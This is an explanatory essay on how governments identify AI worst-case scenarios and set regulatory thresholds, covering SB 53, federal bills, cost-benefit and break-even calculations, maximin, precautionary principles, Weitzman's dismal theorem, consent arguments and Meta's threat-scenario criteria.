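# Worst-case scenarios from AI that justify government regulation: how they are identified and who decides

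## What a worst-case scenario is and what a government can do about one

In AI regulation, a worst-case scenario is a description of a chain of events that ends in the most severe harm an analyst still considers possible enough to plan for. American lawmakers have begun to write rules around such scenarios, and several of their texts define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses this threshold, as shown in the copy held by AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that reached Congress in July 2026, also uses it. A federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic has lobbied for uses the same threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's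 proposed AI safety bill*.

In July 2025, a California Assembly analysis of SB 53 gave the bill's threshold for a worst-case scenario as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September, a second Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, with the dollar figure unchanged. Legislators chose both casualty thresholds, which no test of an AI model could have produced, and their choice determines which events the state prepares for.

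### Severity, probability, reversibility and uncertainty

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A regulator who looked only at the product would treat a one-in-100 chance of 50 deaths the same as a one-in-100-million chance of 50 million deaths, because both come to half an expected death.

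Most people would not, and one reason is reversibility. A city can rebuild a billion dollars' worth of property. Nobody can bring back 50 people who died, but the society around them survives, investigates and changes its rules. As the harm grows, less of the society that could repair it remains.

Uncertainty, as distinct from probability, concerns how well founded a probability estimate is. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that such limits rest on accident data and well-understood ways of failing. AI has no comparable record that could disprove either warnings of catastrophe or dismissals of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's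 future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). President Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, usually defined in the United States as at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The world's population is roughly 160 million times that 50-casualty floor, so someone can accept one risk as a reason to legislate and doubt the other. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* urges policymakers to understand the existential threat but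 to spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

### Why a worst case has no natural end

American environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI. Under rules that took effect in 1979, a federal agency that lacked important information about the harm a project might do, and could not obtain it at a tolerable cost, had to include a "worst case analysis" in its environmental impact statement. Six years later the Council on Environmental Quality (1985), the White House body that wrote the rule, proposed to scrap it. Many commenters had told the Council that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding one more variable to the scenario. Paul Slovic, a risk-perception researcher, wrote that no one knew how to do such an analysis. Courts were still enforcing the rule. One ordered the Bureau of Land Management to write an analysis assuming that herbicides in federal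 forests cause cancer, although the bureau protested that it had no credible data for this and would be guessing.

AI scenarios grow in the same way. Suppose a model helps a novice make a pathogen. The pathogen could also be unusually contagious, a cyberattack could shut the hospitals in the same week, and the authorities could misread the first cases. Each addition makes the outcome worse but the whole scenario less likely, because every condition has to hold. If four conditions each have a one-in-ten chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. People can keep adding conditions for as long as their audience accepts the lower odds.

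So someone has to choose where the analysis stops. The Council on Environmental Quality asked the public whether to set the limit by severity, probability or scientific credibility. Its 1983 draft guidance would have excused agencies from the analysis below some minimum probability, but the Council withdrew it after critics objected that it would undercut the study of unlikely disasters with severe consequences. In its final rule, the Council (1986) chose scientific credibility, requiring agencies to evaluate low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the underlying statute does not require a worst-case analysis.

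That seems a sensible place to stop, but people can still disagree about what counts as "credible". Toxicologists have settled methods for testing whether a herbicide causes cancer. But the evidence on whether an AI system could escape its developer's control consists of laboratory tests, smaller incidents and argument, and informed people disagree about how much weight to give it.

### Four kinds of threshold and one invented model

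A regulator who has picked a scenario still needs a threshold for when officials should act. Governments and companies set these thresholds in four different units, which can lead to very different decisions about the same model. Suppose a company finishes training a model called Larch, using 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A **compute threshold** is a number of those operations above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so Larch is over the European threshold. SB 53 covers "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and identifies them by training above 10^26 operations, which Larch does not reach. The difference reflects a choice about which developers to regulate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the 10^26 threshold in a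 2023 US executive order as aimed only at models beyond the frontier of the day, while the European threshold also covered models already at it.

A company can measure the compute used to train a model, and even forecast it, before training ends, but compute is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that better data, better design and more efficient algorithms can all make a model more capable without more compute. A huge model may also have only harmless abilities. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both conclude that compute should be used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

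A **capability threshold** is a specified level of what a model can do. Suppose the threshold is "gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon". Larch has crossed it if novices using Larch succeed at laboratory planning tasks that matter for making a dangerous pathogen, while novices using a search engine fail. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These thresholds are more closely related to harm than a count of operations is, but they don't account for who will use the model or what safeguards it will have.

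A **risk threshold** takes those into account by setting a limit on the probability of a given harm. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year that Larch causes an attack with more than 50 casualties that would not have happened without it. Analysts call this added danger the marginal risk, and its size depends on the baseline, which might be people with a search engine or people with a rival's model. The company's analysts estimate a 1 in 50 chance that someone attempts such an attack in a given year, a 1 in 10 chance that the attacker gets past Larch's safeguards, and a 1 in 20 chance that Larch's help turns a failure into a success. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, which is below the threshold. A sceptical outsider who thinks the safeguards fail half the time would get 1 in 2,000 for the same model, which is above it.

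An **outcome threshold** is a set amount of harm, such as the 50 casualties in SB 53. Larch has hurt nobody, so it has not crossed such a threshold if only past harm counts. But lawmakers seldom want to wait for the harm to happen, and SB 53 applies its figure to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event. Under their own frameworks, some companies instead assess future harm by naming an intolerable outcome, describing the routes to it, and testing whether the model would uniquely enable one of them.

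Larch is thus above the EU's threshold but below California's. It exceeds the capability threshold, has not crossed the outcome threshold, and is disputed on risk. This is awkward for regulators, because the closer a threshold is to the harm people care about, the harder it is to measure before the harm occurs. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. That seems right for now, though the capability thresholds would still depend on shaky probability estimates.

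### From publication duties to bans

The consequences when a model crosses a threshold can be very mild. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that centres on internal and external safety auditors. California goes further and requires its largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, though it does not prescribe how safe a model must be. Developers there must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

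An emergency order is a temporary command to stop or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A licence requires the developer to satisfy an official before proceeding, rather than letting the developer proceed until an official finds a reason to intervene. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, as a full licensing regime that requires approval before release.

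Bans are the strictest measures. The European Union prohibits certain uses of AI. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written while the AI Act was still a draft, gives social scoring as an example. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban a kind of system by permanently forbidding companies to develop or deploy "superintelligence". As of early December 2026, every binding federal measure in this range, from audits to the ban, was still a proposal.

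### Why a report may need less evidence than a ban

Simple arithmetic shows why the strength of evidence needed to justify a rule should depend on the rule. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster without the rule, *H* the harm the disaster would do, *e* the share of the expected harm that the rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *H*).

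In an invented example, a disaster would cause $1 billion in harm. A reporting duty that costs $1 million and prevents 5% of the expected harm is worth its cost once *p*, the probability of the disaster, exceeds 1 in 50. A ban that prevents all of the harm but costs $10 billion in lost benefits would not be worth it even if the disaster were certain. If the harm were $1 trillion, the same ban would be worth its cost once *p* exceeded 1 in 100. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion can therefore support duties to publish and report, but the case for a costly ban has to rest on much larger harms, for which the evidence is weakest. Some people reject this kind of weighing. Defenders of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and of some versions of the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious threat before it is proved, would give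 the worst outcome more weight than its probability alone would give it.

Incident reports also produce evidence, which a ban on development mostly does not. In SB 53, California's legislators justify these reports as a way for the government to monitor and assess dangerous capabilities as they emerge. The federal Frontier Act, as introduced, would set an even lower threshold for reporting. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists four kinds of reportable incident. Only one requires that any harm has occurred, so a developer would have to report a loss of control that hurt nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the government would therefore learn a great deal but could act only on large events.

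Whether that mismatch is a fault depends on whether smaller failures come before a disaster. If they do, inexpensive reports give officials time to gather evidence for stronger measures. If the first clear sign is the catastrophe itself, the reports come too late, and waiting for them amounts to deciding to do nothing.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about AI disasters often confuse three questions: which scenarios are possible, which of those are bad and likely enough to justify coercion, and who has the authority to answer. Biologists, computer scientists and security testers can help answer the first. Their expertise gives them no special authority on the second, because it involves value judgements. Koessler and colleagues list these judgements as how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty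 in all of these. A virologist may know better than anyone whether Larch helps to make a pathogen and still have no better claim than other citizens to say how much danger the public should accept in return for new medicines.

Laws and proposals differ on who has the authority to decide. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set limits on risk, but SB 53 leaves developers to define the thresholds in their own frameworks. Under the bill that Anthropic supports, an independent evaluator who saw a catastrophe coming would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release.

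SB 53 might not cover Larch even if its developer, the state of California and the testers all agreed that it helps novices towards building a weapon and that the danger is too great. If Larch is the largest model the company has trained, the law does not apply to it, because its training used 4 × 10^25 operations and the law's threshold is 10^26.

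## Ethical arguments for acting on an unlikely disaster

Comparing a disaster's expected harm with the cost of preventing it requires measuring both in the same units, so when the harm is death, somebody has to put a price on a life. American agencies already do this, using what economists call the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $13 million to prevent, on average, one death. The agencies base their figures mainly on the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs.

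### The break-even probability

If harm is counted in deaths, a rule passes the break-even test when its yearly cost *C* is less than *p* × *r* × *N* × *V*, where *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that probability the rule removes, *N* is the number of deaths and *V* is the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation's main value for *V* in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. A round $13 million allows for inflation since then.

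At $13 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $13 trillion. A rule that costs $10 billion a year and removes the whole risk would pay for itself if the disaster's probability were above 0.077% a year, or about one in 1,300. If the rule removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 0.77% a year, or about one in 130. The choice of *V* matters much less, since the first break-even probability varies only from 0.06% to 0.14% across the department's full 2021 range.

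The result is very different for 50 casualties, the minimum that American bills use. Fifty deaths are valued at $650 million, so a rule costing $10 billion a year would fail the test even if it prevented such an event every year. Removing a 1-in-5,000 annual chance of 50 deaths is worth $130,000 a year.

Public argument is mostly about *p*, the probability of the disaster, but *r*, the share of the danger that regulation removes, matters just as much, and people know even less about it. Nobody has measured how much a duty to publish a safety framework reduces the danger. The multiplication also counts a million deaths in one month the same as a million separate deaths, although a society that loses a million people at once may lose its hospitals and government too.

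In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, suggested a way to judge spending on disaster prevention when the disaster's probability is unknown. He divided what a government spends on preventing the disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is roughly the probability the government is acting on, even if no official has written it down. If the result is one in a billion and the responsible scientists think the probability is one in a million, the government is spending too little. This method forces people who call a precaution excessive to say how unlikely they think the disaster is, though it doesn't establish the true probability.

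### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley apply the expected-value test to the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such an event over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

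They then estimate that a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, pathogen detection, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test that counts only benefits to Americans. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

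The 0.1-percentage-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth. Readers may well agree, but the argument has a bigger gap for AI, because the package does not restrict developers. For AI, it provides up to $10 billion for safety and governance work. By Shulman and Thornley's own cautious method, that spending would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000 to be worthwhile.

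A restriction that slowed AI enough to cost Americans $3 trillion over the decade would have to lower the risk by about 0.46 percentage points to justify its cost, or by 0.19 points with the less cautious inputs that Shulman and Thornley also try ($11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate). Ord's 10% estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, is about one point a decade. On the cautious inputs, then, the restriction would have to remove nearly half of the AI risk that Ord sees in the decade. Someone who accepts Ord's estimates could therefore support funding the research but oppose the restriction.

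Longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity's distant future goes, can make a much stronger argument. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, and if their absence is an overwhelming moral loss, then almost any reduction in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much. A government that acted on it would pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies and would build sealed underground colonies, while cutting Social Security to fund them. Voters would vote it out of office. Shulman and Thornley therefore want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they believe would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their objection is partly about what voters will accept, which doesn't show that the longtermists' moral premise is false.

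### Maximin under Gardiner's conditions

Unlike the calculations so far, maximin needs no probability, because it compares options only by their worst outcomes. This makes it attractive when informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from zero to one in four. But it is unworkable as a general rule for living. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin he would have to choose the tedious job, because the flight to Chicago might crash.

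John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suits only unusual situations, and he listed their features. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner used that list to set three conditions for when precaution is reasonable in environmental policy. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to discount the ones they have. They must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have possible outcomes that they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that imagining a disaster is not enough to stop a project.

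AI plausibly meets the condition about probabilities, although how much to trust the forecasts is itself in dispute.

The weakest part of the argument is its condition about gains. Rawls had in mind people who already have enough and would be risking it for a little more. A comfortable person might see more capable software as a small gain, but someone with an incurable disease, or a family living on two dollars a day, has a lot to gain above the minimum. The condition fits much better when the choice is between releasing the most capable system this year and releasing it in three years, because the delay would lose only three years of benefits.

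Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is easiest to defend when the worst outcome is unacceptable. Human extinction is unacceptable if anything is. The fifty deaths that the statutes use as a threshold would be terrible, but Americans tolerate about 41,000 road deaths every year, and nobody applies maximin to cars. An advocate of maximin therefore cannot rely on the statutes' threshold. The argument works for outcomes close to the loss of everything, for which there is the least evidence.

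Much therefore depends on how "realistic" is interpreted. The word serves the same purpose as "credible" in the American rules on environmental impact statements, and its meaning is just as open to disagreement.

The cautious option also has a worst case. If one country forbids its companies to build a powerful system, the worst realistic outcome might be that a less careful government builds it first. If that would be as bad as the outcome the ban was supposed to prevent, maximin gives no reason to prefer the ban. Maximin favours a precaution only when the precaution's own worst outcome is tolerable, which is probably true of a delay for safety testing but may not be true of a unilateral halt lasting many years.

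*There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a more basic criticism of Gardiner, challenging his claim to have captured what people find compelling in the standard environmental cases. It offers several precautionary practices from navigation instead, and argues that such practices are too varied to rank from weak to strong, let alone to place Gardiner's version in the middle. Keeping well clear of a charted reef and slowing down in fog are both cautious, but neither is a stronger version of the other. Much of AI policy is similar. Staged release, incident reporting and secure storage of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) address different dangers, and a legislator can defend each without a theory of precaution.

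Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, considers two justifications for giving the worst case special attention. The first is ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding as though the unfavourable probabilities were true when nobody can assign precise ones. The second is risk-avoidance, which allows a person to give bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. Buchak finds risk-avoidance the better foundation and shows that it can support paying more attention to the worst case without ignoring other outcomes.

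In her formal theory, a cautious person might square the probability of escaping the disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the chance of escape is 99%, and its square is about 98%, so the disaster counts as if its probability were 2%. For small risks, this attitude doubles the weight of the worst outcome. For the $10 billion rule, it would roughly halve the break-even probability of 0.077%, so a rule that had fallen far short of passing would still fail.

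### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

The best-known objection to precaution is that it forbids everything. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, raised it against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require a regulator to stop an activity that might do serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Under such a rule, a regulator would have to block the release of an AI model that might help to make a pathogen. But the model might also have found a treatment for the next epidemic, so withholding it might do serious harm too, and nobody has shown withholding to be safe. The principle therefore prohibits both releasing the model and withholding it. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) accepts that the weakest versions are sensible, and gives the example of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone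 cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version is hard to object to, but it offers little guidance because it leaves open how anyone would know that a measure is cost-effective.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, takes a middle position and separates two reasons for extra care. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he argues, they should pay to keep open the possibility of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for an option. When catastrophe is possible, he argues that they should take special precautions against the worst case.

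The idea of keeping an option open applies fairly well to AI. A company that lets outsiders use a model through its own servers can later withdraw access, but once it publishes the weights, copies spread and no order can recall them. Delaying publication by a year gives the regulator a chance to decide with better information. But delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient whom the model could have helped may die during that year, or a government may give its rivals a permanent lead. Keeping the option open is worthwhile only if the regulator will learn something in the meantime, which is an argument for using the delay to run tests.

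In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three foundations for a principle about catastrophe. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits long after they have left office. The third foundation is the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't.

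The first two describe mistakes. They are reasons to calculate expected value correctly and then act on the result, and an economist who rejects every precautionary principle could accept them. The same mistakes can also lead people to do too much. A vivid story about a rogue machine may frighten people into forgetting how unlikely the event is, and Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) is as much about overreaction as about neglect. Only the distinction between risk and uncertainty requires more than a correct calculation. Here Sunstein faces the question that Gardiner's conditions try to answer, which is how little a government must know about the probabilities before it may stop relying on expected value.

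Most replies to the charge of paralysis narrow the principle. If a precaution must address a realistic catastrophe and its own worst case must be tolerable, the principle no longer rules out every choice. But it then gives no guidance on most decisions. Where a restriction and its absence both carry a realistic chance of catastrophe, as many people believe about a race between the United States and China, someone has to compare the two chances, which again requires estimating probabilities.

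### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Posner complained that such disasters are hard to respond to rationally because their probability is low and often unknown. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what standard economic theory would advise in that situation, and got an alarming answer. He was writing about the climate, but his mathematics also applies to other disasters.

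Suppose future changes in people's consumption follow a bell curve. Extreme losses are then so rare that an analyst can ignore those beyond some point with almost no effect on the result. But if the analyst has to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, they must give some probability to the curve being much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve that looks nearly the same in the middle but is much thicker at the ends, which statisticians call fat tails. The probability of a loss still shrinks towards zero as the loss gets larger, but far more slowly than under a bell curve.

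An extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer people are, and it is worth a great deal to someone near starvation. In what he called the dismal theorem, Weitzman proved that, under quite general conditions, this value rises faster than the probability falls as the possible disasters get worse. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is then infinite, and a society that took the result literally would give up nearly everything today for a little protection against disaster.

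The theorem can't be used without a limit, which Weitzman supplied by assuming a level of consumption below which people die. He tied that level to a number, λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation or life on Earth. It is the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own end, measured in multiples of a year's consumption. The figure for one person's life is around 100, and Weitzman supposed that it would be much higher for civilisation and tried 1,000. With that value, and a conventional assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its worth, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of its end.

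The 83% comes from Weitzman's formula. With λ at 1,000, the welfare of a society that consumes a fraction *c* of its present income is 1,001 − 1/*c*, with death at zero. At present, *c* is 1 and welfare is 1,000, so a 0.5% chance of losing it all lowers expected welfare by 5 points. Spending 83% of consumption on safety also lowers welfare by 5 points, because *c* falls to one sixth and 1,001 − 6 is 995. If λ is 100, the same 0.5% risk lowers expected welfare by only half a point, and the society should pay up to 33% of its consumption. Nobody knows how to measure λ, yet changing it from 1,000 to 100 reduces the justified spending by 50 percentage points of consumption.

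Weitzman knew this, and most of the article's later pages are about it. He asked whether his "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress if people took it too literally, and said he did not know the full answers to the questions it raised. But he rejected the habit of treating small, vague probabilities as zero. He wanted governments to decide case by case whether the theorem matters, by asking how much past data and background knowledge limit the possible damage. He found no reassurance about the climate comparable to what he found for asteroids and modified crops. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and natural selection has tested so many genetic combinations that an escaped gene from a modified crop is unlikely to take over in the wild.

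Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the disasters whose worst case might be comparable to that of climate change. He thought none of them nearly as critical as climate change, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than "raw intuition". By his own test, AI now looks like a strong candidate. There is no long record of highly capable systems in which to count failures, and no known principle limits the damage they could do, as natural selection does for stray genes. Weitzman drew his admittedly crude estimates of the tail from 22 published studies of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Nobody has similar evidence for AI, so the structure of his argument applies to it but his estimates do not.

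William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the leading models of climate policy, replied the same year. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) grants that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) explains that the expected loss is infinite only if the distribution has a fat tail and the possible loss has no upper limit.

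The loss from an AI disaster may have such a cap. If only people now alive count, the worst outcome is the death of about 8 billion people, an appalling but finite loss. Weitzman's article already addresses this case. Capping the loss replaces the infinity with a very large number, whose size depends on where the analyst sets the cap. Nordhaus and Weitzman both seem to be right. Nordhaus shows that the theorem doesn't force anyone to spend without limit, and Weitzman shows that an analyst who considers only moderate disasters has made the most important decision before the calculation starts. In a follow-up, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Those ideas are the part that AI policy can use, though they don't provide a budget or a threshold.

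The dispute over unlikely AI disasters is one case of a general problem: a tiny probability of a vast loss can dominate every decision. Suppose extinction would prevent 10,000 trillion future lives, an invented figure of the kind used in these debates. Lowering its probability by one part in a quadrillion would then save ten lives in expectation, and a government should prefer doing so to rescuing nine people from a burning building. Few people can accept that conclusion. Some would ignore all probabilities below a cutoff, but any cutoff is arbitrary, and a large danger would be ignored if it were divided into enough small risks. It seems better to ask what evidence supports the estimate. Without evidence, anyone can claim that a precaution lowers the probability of disaster by one part in a quadrillion, and anyone else can claim that it raises the probability by the same amount, so the two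 claims cancel.

The objection weakens the case for regulating AI less than people often suppose. Ord's estimate is around 1% a decade, which is higher than many risks that governments spend heavily on, so anyone who believes it can justify action by ordinary reasoning. The estimate might be wrong, but that is a separate objection from saying the probability is too small to act on.

### What stopping would cost

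A restriction on AI can also deprive people of benefits, and the break-even sum counts this loss only if the analyst includes it in *C*. The Frontier Act contains its own test of benefits against risks. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, examines the trade-off explicitly in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He asks under what conditions society should continue the rapid progress of AI and under what conditions it should stop, and treats neither answer as the default. In a lecture on the working version, which Markus' Academy (2023) summarised, he presented two models in which an imaginary planner chooses whether to use AI.

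Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as society keeps developing it, and that each year of development carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When development stops, the danger ends and people keep the living standard they have reached. Suppose too that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it, and that welfare rises by the same amount each time income doubles (economists call this log utility). Welfare then starts at 6, and each year of development adds 0.1 but carries an expected loss of 1% of the current level. Under these assumptions, society should continue until welfare reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain. That takes 40 years. People would then consume about 55 times as much as today, but there is about a one in three chance that AI would have killed everyone by that point.

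If extra income loses its value faster, at the rate in Weitzman's example, but growth and danger stay the same, the planner should stop after about four and a half years. By then people would be about 57% richer and the cumulative risk would be a little over 4%. Someone who already has a house, a doctor and enough to eat gains little from a fifty-fold rise in income and would lose everything in a catastrophe. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about whether to run it for four years or forty, because they value extra income differently.

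Medical progress changes this result. Extra money is worth less to the rich, but an extra decade of life may be worth as much to them as to anyone. If AI would double everyone's remaining years from 40 to 80, a person who cared only about their own expected years would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for those extra years. Most people will recoil from that, perhaps because they care about children and people not yet born, whom the calculation leaves out. They may also notice that nobody has shown that the treatments and the danger must arrive together. If a slower path gives the same treatments ten years later at a tenth of the risk, the loss from caution is the deaths that the treatments would have prevented in those ten years. That loss is large, and advocates of a pause should state it, but it is much smaller than the loss from never having the treatments.

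The strength of this objection depends on the proposed regulation. Forgone benefits may be the largest consideration in judging a permanent ban on superintelligence, but they hardly matter for a duty to report incidents. How much they matter for a delay of a year or two depends on what safety work gets done in that time. Jones has since examined how much to spend on such work in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), starting from American spending during the Covid-19 pandemic.

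### Risks that people have not agreed to

All these rules are based on a risk's possible results. Another argument for regulation concerns who imposes the risk on whom. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 1% chance of death does nothing wrong if the patient understood the odds and agreed. Performing it on a sleeping stranger would be seriously wrong, even if the operation succeeded and improved the stranger's prospects. The expected value may be the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the second is wrong.

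On this view, a company whose own chief executive thinks the system it is training might cause a disaster owes the rest of the world more than a favourable cost-benefit ratio. Its staff and investors chose to take part, but a farmer in Bangladesh gets no shares and has no way to decline. The usual remedy is to compensate people harmed by a risk imposed on them, but after the worst outcomes nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The case for permission beforehand is therefore stronger than it is for ordinary industrial hazards.

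A strict requirement of consent, though, would make modern life impossible, because anyone put at risk could veto the activity. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and aircraft do the same to the people below. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes on the ethics of risk, proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians put up with cars because they also ride in them, eat food that came by lorry, and live under traffic laws that they can vote to change.

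In principle, one can tell whether AI development belongs to a system like that by asking who receives the gains, whether the people exposed to the risk know what the developers know, and whether they have any say. At present most of them have very little say, which supports disclosure duties and some form of public authorisation even if the danger is estimated to be quite low. This doesn't establish that authorisation should be refused, because citizens might weigh the odds of disaster against the possible cures and decide to let the companies continue.

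The argument from consent can also count against regulation. A woman with motor neurone disease has not agreed to wait five more years for a treatment, and a legislature that delays it makes a choice about her life. Defenders of the argument usually answer that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to provide a new benefit. Many people share that intuition, but it is harder to rely on when the state is stopping someone else from providing the benefit. Her vote at least gives her some say in the decision, while a farmer in Bangladesh bears the risk from American models and cannot vote in American elections.

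## Scenario analysis and risk models

Expected value, maximin and the argument from consent all start from a disaster already described. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an MIT repository that lists a large number of AI risks, some observed and some only potential, with many overlapping entries. A legislature can't write rules against all of them. Analysts usually shorten such a list by naming the outcomes they most want to prevent, tracing the events that could lead to each one, and discarding scenarios that fail a test of plausibility or severity. Then they estimate how likely and harmful the remaining scenarios are.

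*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Meta's four criteria

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published its procedure in some detail. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April. The company's staff begin with a catastrophic outcome, such as people with little skill obtaining known biological or chemical weapons. They then write a "threat scenario" that could bring it about, such as a small group learning enough science to complete a complex laboratory procedure. Next they list the abilities a model would need to help that group, including graduate-level biology and skill at explaining technical work to non-experts. Finally, they test the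 model for those abilities.

An outcome has to meet four criteria to get onto Meta's list:

- **Plausible:** staff can identify a causal pathway to it and can simulate at least one scenario along the way.
- **Catastrophic:** its effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could currently cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill without general-purpose AI.
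- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel its effects at once, or could do nothing feasible to put them right.

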